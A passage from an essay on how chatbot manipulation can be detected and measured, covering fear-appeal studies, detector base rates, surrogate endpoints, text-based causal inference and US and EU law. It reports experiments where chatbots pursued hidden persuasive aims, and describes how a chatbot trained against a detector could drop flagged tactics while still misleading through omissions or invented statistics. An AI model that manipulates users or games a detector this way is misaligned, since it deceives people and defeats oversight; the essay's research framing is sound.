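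Randomised experiments on single tactics give more reason to think that tactics work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on messages that try to frighten people into following advice, usually about health. The articles covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each study, researchers compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one, a neutral one or none.

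On average, the more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also assured people they could protect themselves, when it stressed how serious the danger was and how likely they were to suffer from it, and when it recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated. It was also larger in groups with more women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which such messages generally backfired.

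According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents of fear appeals argue that frightening people provokes defensive reactions and works only in rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a more recent review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies had measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

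Many of these messages also wouldn't count as manipulative under a careful definition, since most health campaigns, like the pictures on cigarette packets, warn about real dangers. A more frightening message may contain more information too. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote a message that tells women one in fourteen of them will develop breast cancer and adds, "You also run that risk!" A woman who then decides to examine herself may be responding to a good reason. So the meta-analysis shows that something a reader can find in the text influences people, but it can't show that groundless fear would influence them as much.

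It also shows how weak a correlation to expect from a tactic that works. If a tactic shifts people by *d* standard deviations and appears in a proportion *p* of messages, its correlation with the outcome is

r = d√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + d²p(1 − p))

An effect of *d* = 0.29 corresponds to a correlation of 0.14 between the tactic and the outcome if half the messages use the tactic, and 0.09 if one in ten does. If a detector's labels correlate at only 0.5 with the true ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, the correlation between its labels and the outcome is half as large, or about 0.04 in the second case. That is close to what Shen and colleagues found with the CLAIM prompt, and 1,035 conversations are too few to distinguish it reliably from zero. The tactics in their study may not have had an effect that large, but their correlations can't rule it out.

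### Three explanations for the weak correlations

Tactics may have no effect, their effects on different people may cancel out, or detectors may miss the tactics that work. Each explanation could be right about some tactics, and testing them requires different experiments.

The evidence on fear suggests that at least some tactics probably have an effect. But guilt trips might do nothing, or a tactic that works on a poster might add little to a long conversation full of arguments. To find out, researchers would have to decide at random who encounters the tactic and keep everything else the same. For instance, a chatbot could insert a guilt trip at a randomly chosen point, so that people who resisted would be no more likely to receive one than people who agreed.

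The PUPPET experiment came close to this design. At every turn, the software randomly selected three tactics and offered them to the chatbot, which could use one or none. Researchers could therefore compare participants whose chatbot was offered a guilt trip at its first turn with those whose chatbot wasn't. The difference would understate the effect of guilt, because the chatbot often wouldn't use the tactic when offered it, but it couldn't result from the chatbot using guilt mainly on people who were hard to persuade.

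An average effect near zero could hide large changes in opposite directions. Tannenbaum and colleagues list two samples from a 1999 study by Keller. People who regularly used condoms moved toward what a frightening message recommended by 0.66 standard deviations, while people who didn't use them moved away from it by 0.68. The groups had only 34 and 27 members, so the true effects may have been much smaller. Still, people running a campaign would want to know if their message worked only on those who were already doing what it asked.

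Researchers can look for such differences by estimating the effect separately for different kinds of people, as Costello and colleagues did, or by checking how much the outcomes vary. If a guilt trip moves half the participants up 10 points and the other half down 10, the average stays the same, but the ratings will usually spread out. However, a similar spread with and without the tactic wouldn't prove that it affects everyone equally.

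Opposite effects that cancel out would explain the results of Akbulut and colleagues more easily than those of Shen and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues counted flipped beliefs, so one person whom a tactic put off could offset another whom it persuaded. But the PUPPET study used absolute shifts, which would count both as large changes, so tactics that drove people in opposite directions should have produced a positive correlation. The effects would cancel there only if the tactics made some people move more than they otherwise would and others less, perhaps because those others became suspicious and stopped listening.

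Finally, the features that change minds may not be ones that manipulation detectors check for. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Resistant participants who drew out more claims by arguing can't explain this pattern, because the researchers assigned the chatbots' instructions at random and compared the average number of claims and the average opinion under each instruction.

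A detector of manipulation should ignore honest facts, however persuasive they are. But it should flag facts that the chatbot invented or selected to mislead, and a prompt written to detect bullying in films is unlikely to catch them. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing a detector's labels with a better record of what the chatbot did. In the PUPPET study, the chatbots with hidden aims had to name the tactic they were using at each turn. If those records predicted movement toward the hidden aim and the detectors' labels did not, the detectors would be at least partly at fault.

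### What a weak correlation can refute

Even if better experiments found that guilt trips never change anyone's mind, the tactics definition could still be correct. Calling a guilt trip manipulative doesn't imply that it will succeed, just as calling a statement a lie doesn't imply that anyone will believe it. Shen and colleagues similarly think the detectors can still be valuable for finding deceptive language or unethical strategies. The intention definition doesn't depend on success either.

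The evidence does count against measuring only tactics or only changes in belief. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, a company that removed the instruction to use manipulative tactics would have cut the share of replies containing them from 30.3% to 8.8%. It could have reported this as a great improvement, but the chatbot would still have flipped 46% of opposing beliefs, compared with 49% before. A regulator who looked only at beliefs would have seen two nearly identical chatbots, even though one used guilt, fear and the other tactics more than three times as often.

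Akbulut and colleagues therefore treat the use of such tactics as a harm in itself, separate from any harm that results, and recommend measuring both. People who define manipulation only by changed beliefs would reject the claim that the tactics are harmful in themselves. They would still have to run the experiments, because none of the detectors tested so far can measure how much a conversation changed anyone's beliefs.

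## Which definitions a classifier can learn and which need an experiment

No amount of training lets a program determine something that its input leaves open. Suppose a platform knew the motives of 1,000 people who had sent the message about the plane crashes, and 700 were like Ben and 300 like Ana. A program that saw only the text would have to give every copy the same label. It would do best to answer "manipulative" every time, which would be correct for 70% of the senders. More examples would make the 70% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't help the program tell one sender from another.

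The program would also need labelled examples, and in real life somebody would have to find out which senders were like Ben. A classifier can therefore learn a definition only as far as its input determines the label and someone can supply correct labels. The table applies both conditions to the four definitions.

| Definition | What fixes the label | Who could supply it | What a text classifier could reach | Experiment needed |
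|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | The wording and, for some tactics, the facts | Trained annotators, with someone to check the facts | Tactics visible in the wording, such as name-calling, but only candidates for false urgency | None |
| Intention | What the speaker believed and was aiming at | An honest speaker, whoever wrote a chatbot's instructions, or researchers who change the speaker's situation | How often people who write such messages have such an aim | On speakers |
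| Interference with reasoning | What the listener noticed and how she made up her mind | Researchers who vary disclosure or the quality of arguments, once somebody has set a standard of good reasoning | Some fallacies and contradictions, and an estimate of how readers will respond | On audiences |
| Changed beliefs | The gap between beliefs after the message and beliefs under the baseline | Researchers who assign messages at random | A prediction of the average effect on people like those tested | On audiences |

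Some definitions combine several rows. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI output manipulative if it is likely to influence people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. A well-informed annotator can check for misrepresentation. She can also predict how an output is likely to affect its readers, but only an experiment on readers can show how accurate her predictions are.

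What a program can learn also depends on what it receives besides the conversation. A company that runs a chatbot has the chatbot's instructions as well as its conversations. If those instructions include a secret order to promote one brand of insurance, a program that reads them can easily find the hidden aim. Intention may therefore be easier to label in a chatbot than in a person, at least when the aim comes from the instructions and not from training.

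### Disputed labels and missing context

Even for tactics, disagreement among annotators limits the accuracy that anyone can measure. The two annotators in the earlier example of kappa agreed on 80 of 100 messages. Suppose every message has a right answer, and the annotators are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently. Each is then right about 89% of the time, since 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80. If a perfect program were scored against one annotator's labels, it would be marked wrong on about 11 messages in 100. A program that had learned to reproduce that annotator's mistakes could get a better score.

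Extra annotators help if the disagreements are mistakes, but not if readers simply react differently. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom to read comments from an online debating forum and rank them by how convincing they were. Some participants put a comment first that others put last, and none of them was wrong about their own reaction. A developer could train a program to predict what share of readers would apply a label like "convincing" or "frightening", but would have to specify which readers.

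Missing context is sometimes easier to fix. A developer can give the program a search engine, earlier messages or complaints about the sender. With a search engine, the program could look up how safe flying is, but it still couldn't find out whether a landlord really wants the sister's deposit by midnight. Omissions are harder, because the program would need a list of what the speaker should have mentioned, and people who disagree about a subject usually disagree about that list too.

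### One manipulative conversation in a hundred

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 90 manipulative conversations and 990 others, so about 92% of its alarms would be false.

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
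|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only one flag in twelve is correct. The detector is 90% accurate overall, less than the 99% a program could achieve by never flagging anything. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of harmless conversations instead of 10%.

This problem doesn't show up in the usual tests because so many of the conversations in them are manipulative. If 69% of the conversations were manipulative, as in the part of MentalManip where the annotators all agreed, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. The most accurate model on that dataset would raise about 4,600 false alarms in the 10,000 conversations if it flagged harmless ones as often as it did in testing. It would probably raise fewer on ordinary chat than on the dataset's film dialogues.

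Whether 990 false alarms matter depends on how the flags are used. A moderator who read all 1,080 flagged conversations would find 90 manipulative ones, compared with about 11 in a random sample of the same size, so flagging would greatly reduce the reading needed to find each one. But a platform that automatically blocked every flagged conversation would block 11 innocent ones for each manipulative one.

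### Labels from experiments

Annotators cannot provide the labels needed for the definition based on changed beliefs, but researchers can produce them by experiment. They would collect many messages, randomly assign each participant to one message or to the baseline, and calculate each message's average effect on beliefs. They could then train a program to predict these effects from the text, and test it on new messages and new people.

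The labels would be expensive and imprecise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and 100 people read each message, chance alone would typically put a message's average off by 2 points, which is as large as many real effects. A program can still learn from imprecise labels if there are enough of them, because the errors partly cancel out. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained language models on them (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). On studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions matched the real distribution of answers 26% better than before training and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

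A program that predicts people's answers well may still predict a message's effect badly. The models in the PUPPET study predicted all of a person's change, including any that would have happened anyway. To predict the effect, a program has to estimate what people would believe with the message and without it, then subtract. Small errors in those estimates can produce a large error in the difference. If the true averages are 58 with the message and 57 without it, and the program predicts 60 and 55, each prediction is off by only 2 points, but the predicted effect is 5 points instead of 1.

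In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 interventions to encourage concern about the climate. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, hardly worse than the 23 or 24 of simple statistical methods trained on real answers. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with just over 4 for the statistical methods.

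### When a score can stand in for an outcome

In medical trials, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that substitutes for the outcome researchers care about. For example, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examines whether relapses in the first year of multiple sclerosis treatment can substitute for disability after two years. A text score used in place of measuring changed beliefs would also be a surrogate.

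Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the statistical theory to a 1989 paper by Prentice. He required that a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His main criterion is that the surrogate must capture the whole of the treatment's influence on the outcome. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, then

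P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received must not improve your prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both.

For manipulation, *Z* could be which of two chatbots a person talked to, *S* could be the detector's score for the conversation, and *T* could be the person's belief afterwards. The score meets the main criterion if people whose conversations had the same score have the same average belief afterwards, whichever chatbot they used. A count of tactics probably wouldn't meet this criterion, because in Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies the chatbot that used far more tactics flipped hardly any more beliefs than the other.

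A correlation across individuals isn't enough to justify a surrogate, according to British guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor. They describe methods that combine many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. A developer could similarly check whether, among 30 pairs of chatbots, the pairs that differ most in score also differ most in their effect on beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues' result for factual claims is closer to this kind of evidence because they compared averages across experimental conditions. The number of factual claims might therefore be a fair surrogate for persuasion, but not for manipulation, since honest speakers make them too.

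Prentice's criteria are demanding, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes them as important in theory but of limited use in practice. A surrogate that meets them can still fail because, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause. This can produce the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

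### Training a chatbot against the detector

Something like the surrogate paradox could arise when a developer uses a detector to train a chatbot. Suppose today's misleading sales chatbots tend to use guilt trips and leave out inconvenient facts, but only the omissions change beliefs. A detector that counts guilt trips would still predict effects well, because the two occur together. People might move 12 points toward a false belief after conversations with guilt trips, and only 2 points after conversations without them.

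The developer now trains a chatbot to make sales and penalizes it for every flag. The chatbot can avoid the penalty by dropping the guilt trips, and keep its sales by still leaving out the same facts. Its score then falls to that of an honest chatbot, but it still moves people 12 points. Prentice's criterion no longer holds, because among conversations with a score of zero, the effect depends on whether the chatbot was trained against the detector. This can happen without the developer intending it. If the training also led the chatbot to replace guilt with invented statistics, the score could improve while the chatbot misled customers more.

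Li and Ji's results show that merely selecting a method by the wrong measure can make estimates worse. They compared ways of prompting their models and, as a researcher with no experimental results yet would, chose the one that best reproduced individual answers in the control group. That method gave the models examples of answers from similar people. Compared with basic prompting, it made the estimates of the messages' effects worse in eight of nine tests. For one model's estimates of how people would act, the average error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different method improved the estimates in eight of the nine tests, but using the same selection rule would not reliably have led to it.

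This is only an analogy, since nobody in that study trained a speaker to avoid a detector, and the measure was a weak guide from the start. A detector that responded to the cause of changed beliefs would be harder to evade. Developers could also keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checking, although it might miss the same omissions. Running a new audience experiment after the training is safer, because the old relation between scores and beliefs came from chatbots that had not been trained to avoid the detector.

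### Isolating the effect of wording

To build a detector that responds to causes, researchers need to know which features of a text change minds. They can insert a guilt trip into conversations at random, so that resistant listeners are no more likely than others to hear one, but the conversations may still differ in more than guilt. Removing "After everything I've done for you" from the brother's text about the deposit would make it shorter and would also remove a reminder of a debt his sister may really owe. If she then became less likely to pay, it could be because she felt less guilty or because she had one fewer reason to help.

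Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a feature like guilt a latent treatment, because researchers can change it only by changing the text. They show that assigning texts to people at random isn't enough to isolate its effect. Any other feature that changes along with it must either have no effect or be something the researchers can adjust for. The effect can also depend on the rest of the text. If *b* stands for all the other features that matter, the average effect of guilt is

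Σ (E[Y(guilt, *b*)] − E[Y(no guilt, *b*)]) · P(*b*)

where the sum runs over the different kinds of text and P(*b*) is how common each kind is. Suppose guilt raises compliance by 6 points when a relative asks for money and lowers it by 2 when a stranger does. If a quarter of requests come from relatives, the average effect is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0. A researcher who tested one message from a brother would conclude that guilt works, while another who tested one message from a charity would conclude that it backfires.

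Fong and Grimmer found this risk in most of the survey experiments they reviewed. Of 29 published in two leading journals between 2015 and 2019, 97% used a single text for each condition, and in 66% another feature could have been responsible for the result. They recommend using many versions, and for their own experiment they wrote many different passages about the protests in Hong Kong, some of which mentioned American legal commitments. Mentioning these commitments increased support for the protesters both times they ran the experiment. Researchers could study guilt in the same way, with requests from relatives, strangers and charities for large and small sums.

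In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote arguments about gun control, immigration or climate change, and other participants edited them to be more or less humble while keeping everything else the same. Readers then gave 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts, and found the humble versions less aggressive but also less informative and less persuasive. Anyone can compare an original with its edited version and judge whether the editor changed anything else. The same procedure would work for guilt trips, though researchers would need to measure readers' beliefs before and after reading, since readers may be wrong about what is persuasive.

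Language models can produce such versions much faster, but they tend to change more than the researcher wants. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered models toward a chosen feature by adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated text. To correct for unwanted changes, a researcher can describe each text numerically and compare only texts with similar descriptions. But a detailed description also includes whether the text contains the feature, so texts with and without the feature never have similar descriptions. Feldman and colleagues removed the information about the feature from the descriptions before comparing texts, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in partly simulated data. Tierney and colleagues had the same problem and found that simple word counts gave better estimates than two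 methods based on language models.

The list of tactics matters too. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, use the term "codebook function" for any rule that reduces a text to a few categories, and a taxonomy of tactics is one. In a 2018 draft of the paper, they explain that estimating a category's effect requires texts with the same code to have the same effect on average. They imagine two descriptions of a political candidate that both mention his military service, but one adds that he was dishonourably discharged. Both could be coded as "military service", even though voters would respond to them differently. "Guilt trip" may likewise cover both "You never call" and "Your father is dying and you never call".

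Researchers often develop their categories by reading the data, which creates another risk. Suppose they notice that messages mentioning children did well, define "appeal to parental guilt" as a tactic, and measure its effect in the same data. They could find a large effect that was due only to chance. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data at random, settling the categories on one part, and then using the other part only once, to estimate the effects.

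### Simulated audiences

All these designs need many participants, so researchers have tried using language models instead of people. In the best-known study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans would in 70 survey experiments that had originally involved 105,165 people. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

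GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects were. The economist Steve Bickley, discussing the later version of the study in *Nature*, reports that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. The most accurate forecasts combined the model's predictions with those of people. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78% accuracy for 276 experiments in real-world settings, with weaker results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects on which people often accuse each other of manipulation.

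Simulations do worse at reproducing individuals. Pohl and colleagues matched each of their 391 participants with a simulated counterpart, which received the same comments and the person's real starting opinion. Five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction. But GPT-5 Mini, whose average was closest to the human one, was off by 0.82 points for a typical person on a five-point scale, the second-worst result of the six. The models also changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A test on such a simulated audience could miss a scam that completely fools a few people and leaves everyone else unmoved.

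The models needed people's real starting opinions, and failed to predict the final ones when they had to generate the starting opinions from a person's age, personality and other details. A developer who wants to test a chatbot on simulated users therefore still has to ask real people for their opinions.

Li and Ji found that simulated people also act on their beliefs too consistently. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at only 0.11 in the real data, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's answers and as high as 0.75 with one way of prompting. This would be a serious fault in a study of nagging, which can change what people do without changing what they believe. The three models Li and Ji used are old and small, and newer ones may do better.

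The choice of simulated listener can affect which chatbot seems most persuasive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares a plain language model as the listener with a simulation built on an explicit network of beliefs. A naive persuader moved the plain model too easily, and switching listeners changed how the leading models ranked as persuaders. A company could therefore choose the listener that made its product look harmless.

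For now, simulated audiences seem most useful for deciding which messages to test on people. They can also help manipulators. Bickley notes that the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination. A model that refuses to write such posts may still rank them.

### The limits of experiments on people

Real audiences give better evidence, but researchers can't ethically lead them into serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small sums and invented products, and Shen and colleagues excluded topics such as self-harm and illegal activity. Shen and colleagues think their results may understate what manipulation can do when more is at stake. The results could also overstate it. In the razor experiment, students with little at stake were more easily influenced by a celebrity, and people might likewise be more careful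 with their savings than with an imaginary investment.

Most experiments also measure beliefs within minutes, but some influences take much longer. A chatbot that gradually made someone dependent on it would be hard to detect in a single ten-turn conversation. Results from one population may not apply to another, as Akbulut and colleagues found when they compared countries. In Shen and colleagues' study, 75% of participants were white, and most already used AI frequently.

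Finally, an experiment on one message measures only that message's effect, but a chatbot writes a new one for every user. Researchers can instead test the chatbot by assigning people at random to different versions of it. Each conversation is then a sample of what that version writes, and the average effect applies to its other conversations with similar people. The result may not hold after an update or a change of instructions, so the developer would have to repeat the test. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o, and the average absolute shift was almost the same, 15.8 points against 15.7. That suggests some results may carry over from one model to another, although noise in people's ratings probably adds about the same amount to both figures.

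## What the law requires to be shown

A regulator could test a suspicious advertisement as researchers test a chatbot, by showing it to a random half of a group of consumers. Usually nobody has run such a test when a case begins, so officials and judges have to decide whether they can rely on their own reading of the words. In the United States, whether they can depends largely on who brings the case.

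Most of the American cases concern deceptive advertising, which is only part of what people call manipulation. They are still useful, because lawyers have argued for decades about what evidence an accusation of deception needs.

### Reading the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national law against deceptive advertising. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) sets three conditions. A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead people, those people must be consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the matter must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC (2016) restated this test in a policy on deceptively formatted advertisements.

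The FTC doesn't have to show that an advertisement deceived anyone or that the advertiser meant to deceive. Intent matters only as evidence. If the advertiser intended an advertisement to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that it is reasonable for consumers to understand it that way. If the advertiser knew that a claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material.

Not every misunderstanding makes a claim deceptive. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery doesn't deceive them by using the name. But the FTC needs to show only that a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers would be misled. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how it would affect an ordinary member of that group, who may be unusually ready to believe in a cure.

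Under the third condition, the FTC treats a deception as material if consumers would probably have chosen differently without it. This resembles the definition of manipulation in terms of changed beliefs, but the FTC often presumes a difference in choice instead of measuring it. It does so for all express claims and for claims about health, safety or cost.

The FTC accepts that examining what a seller presents is sometimes not enough to show what buyers will believe. In one case, its lawyers argued that a company selling unmarked craft products in Alaska led buyers to believe that Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence because looking at the products didn't show what buyers would assume about them.

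### Five ounces of milk

In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how far the FTC may rely on its own reading of an advertisement. Kraft had been losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices, so it ran advertisements that stressed the five ounces of milk in each of its slices and children's need for calcium. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but the milk lost about 30% of its calcium in processing, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Kraft's.

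The FTC found that the advertisements falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices. The advertisements stated neither claim explicitly. The FTC inferred the first from details such as a picture of milk filling a glass to the five-ounce mark, and the word "so", which linked the milk in one sentence to the calcium in the next.

Kraft wanted the court to require evidence from consumers whenever the FTC alleged an implied claim. It argued that an implied claim is, by definition, not stated in the advertisement, and that how people understand an advertisement depends on their education and their experience of the product. It also argued that the five commissioners already knew from the complaint which claims they were looking for.

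The court refused, reasoning that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible. It held that the FTC needs no outside evidence for those that are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". It relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about a lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they would still owe costs. In that case, the risk of deception was so plain that the state didn't need a survey. The court also thought the FTC had more expertise in deceptive advertising than judges do.

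The case gives some reason to doubt that expertise. A second set of advertisements showed children posing for a class photograph. The FTC's administrative law judge, who held the trial, thought they implied that Kraft's slices had more calcium than imitations. The commissioners disagreed, partly because the advertisements didn't compare Kraft's slices with imitations. Very few people noticed the alleged claims in a survey Kraft had commissioned, but the FTC considered some of the consumer tests unsound.

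The Seventh Circuit conceded that there was a compelling policy argument for normally requiring evidence from consumers. Judge Manion, who agreed with the result, worried that a company could test an advertisement, find that it misled nobody, and still lose.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the calcium claim affected sales. The FTC cited a survey in which 71% of respondents called calcium very or extremely important in their decision to buy the slices. Kraft cited one in which only 1.7% said they would stop buying them if they knew about the lost calcium. The court sided with the FTC, which had also pointed out that Kraft kept running the advertisements after several warnings, presumably because it thought the claim increased sales. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence of what they would do, but if the 1.7% figure was right, the claim changed few purchases,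 and someone who defines manipulation by its effects might find very little of it here.

### Asking the audience

A company that thinks a rival's advertisement is misleading can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising. *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2018) explains that consumers can't, because this part of the law protects people engaged in commerce. The company can win by proving that the advertisement is literally false. If the advertisement is literally true but implies something false, the company generally needs evidence of how consumers understood it.

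The Second Circuit explained why in *Johnson & Johnson v. Smithkline Beecham Corp* (1992). A television commercial for the antacid Tums said, truthfully, that Tums contained calcium while its rival Mylanta contained aluminium and magnesium. Mylanta's manufacturer argued that the commercial exploited an unproven belief that aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. The court said that a judge may not decide such a case by "his or her own intuitive reaction" and must find out what message the audience received.

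This is because these lawsuits address harm to a rival, who loses sales only if the public is deceived. If too few people hold the false belief, the rival has not been injured and has no claim. Courts have no fixed threshold for the share of people deceived, but they have found 7.5% too low and accepted figures between 21% and 34%.

Mylanta's manufacturer did present a survey. Interviewers in shopping malls showed the commercial to 300 people who used antacids and asked what ideas it communicated. Only 9 (3%) said anything negative about aluminium. The interviewers then asked 220 of the participants what the commercial communicated about the aluminium and magnesium in the rival products, and how they felt about taking such a product. This time 86 (39%) gave answers that counted against the ingredients. The trial judge trusted the open questions and considered the later ones leading, so the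 manufacturer lost. Even with a survey, the judge had to decide which answers to rely on, because the result depended so much on how the interviewers asked.

The survey also had no control group of people who hadn't seen the commercial, so it couldn't show how many viewers had already distrusted aluminium. The Second Circuit thought a control group would probably be necessary to show a public misperception that could be exploited.

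However, a comparison of beliefs could miss the effect the manufacturer was complaining about. A commercial can exploit an existing fear without spreading it, by reminding worried customers which product contains aluminium. Viewers and non-viewers would then be equally likely to hold the false belief, but fewer viewers would buy Mylanta. A researcher would have to compare what people bought to detect this.

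A company can sometimes win without a consumer survey by showing that its rival deliberately set out to deceive the public and that the conduct was egregious. The court then presumes that consumers were deceived unless the rival proves otherwise. This seems sensible, since a company is unlikely to spend heavily on a deception that it expects to fail, but the presumption could be wrong if the deceiver was incompetent. The court didn't apply it to Tums because the suspicious memos concerned an earlier, withdrawn commercial.

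Unlike a private company, the FTC can also treat an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for making it, since consumers assume that there is one. In the Third Circuit's *Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corp. v. Richardson-Vicks, Inc.* (1990), a manufacturer of cough medicine made a similar argument against a rival's claim that its syrup worked "the instant" children swallowed it. The court ruled that a private company must show that the claim is literally false or actually misleads people, and that showing it has weak scientific support isn't enough.

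Even a good survey may not help a plaintiff if the words are clear. The law firm Patterson Belknap describes a 2011 case in which Pernod Ricard used a survey to argue that the label of Bacardi's "Havana Club" rum misled consumers. The Third Circuit held that the trial court didn't have to consider the survey, because the label's statements were accurate and unambiguous and could not mislead a reasonable consumer. So American judges sometimes prefer their own reading to the audience's, even in private lawsuits.

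### The average consumer in Europe

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 takes an approach closer to the FTC's. According to the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, authorities applying the directive have to show that a practice is likely to affect a purchasing decision by the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. They don't have to prove that it changed anyone's behaviour. Accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it badly, as with Kraft's milk.

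Authorities use their own judgment to decide how the average consumer would typically react, although the European Commission advises them to draw on behavioural research. They don't have to show that a practice would mislead 20% of consumers, or any other share. In 2024 the European Court of Justice said that the average consumer may have cognitive biases, so a trader can't defend a practice just by saying that a perfectly rational buyer would have seen through it.

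### The AI Act, clause by clause

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is aimed specifically at manipulation. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all the conditions in the table. Its wording draws on each of the four definitions of manipulation and adds a requirement of harm.

| Part of the ban | What an authority must show | Related definition |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Tactics, and hidden influence for subliminal techniques |
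| Objective or effect | Someone, or the system itself, aims to distort behaviour materially, or the technique can do so | Intention, or changed beliefs extended to behaviour |
| Impaired decision | The distortion substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision | Interference with reasoning |
| Different decision | People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Changed beliefs, extended to choices |
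| Significant harm | Someone suffers significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | None of the four |

According to *Prohibited practices*, a web page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

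The "or" between "objective" and "effect" means an authority can satisfy that condition without proving intent. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company designs a chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If users can be expected to follow the advice and seriously injure themselves, the ban applies even though the company meant well.

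The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" as covering techniques that "are designed or objectively aim to" influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. This includes even techniques that a system learned from its training data without anyone intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise concludes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the ban can apply when nobody intends to manipulate.

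The ban does not cover a system that manipulates people only incidentally, provided the company took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Investigators would therefore want to know what the company could have foreseen and what it did in response. The company's carelessness is relevant here, much as recklessness is in Baron's account of manipulation.

Intent isn't enough either, because the authority must always show a plausible causal link between the technique and its effect on behaviour. If a company ordered its chatbot to flash images that influenced no one, this would be attempted manipulation under most philosophers' definitions, but it probably wouldn't break this rule.

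The law doesn't require the effect to have happened already. The European Commission asks for enough evidence that it is likely, based on an objective assessment of the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge, and what is known about the system's influence in real life. An experiment like those of Akbulut and colleagues would be useful, but the authority wouldn't have to wait for one. Researchers can run such experiments without breaking the ban, because the AI Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. The exemption for product development doesn't cover companies that test products on people in real-world conditions.

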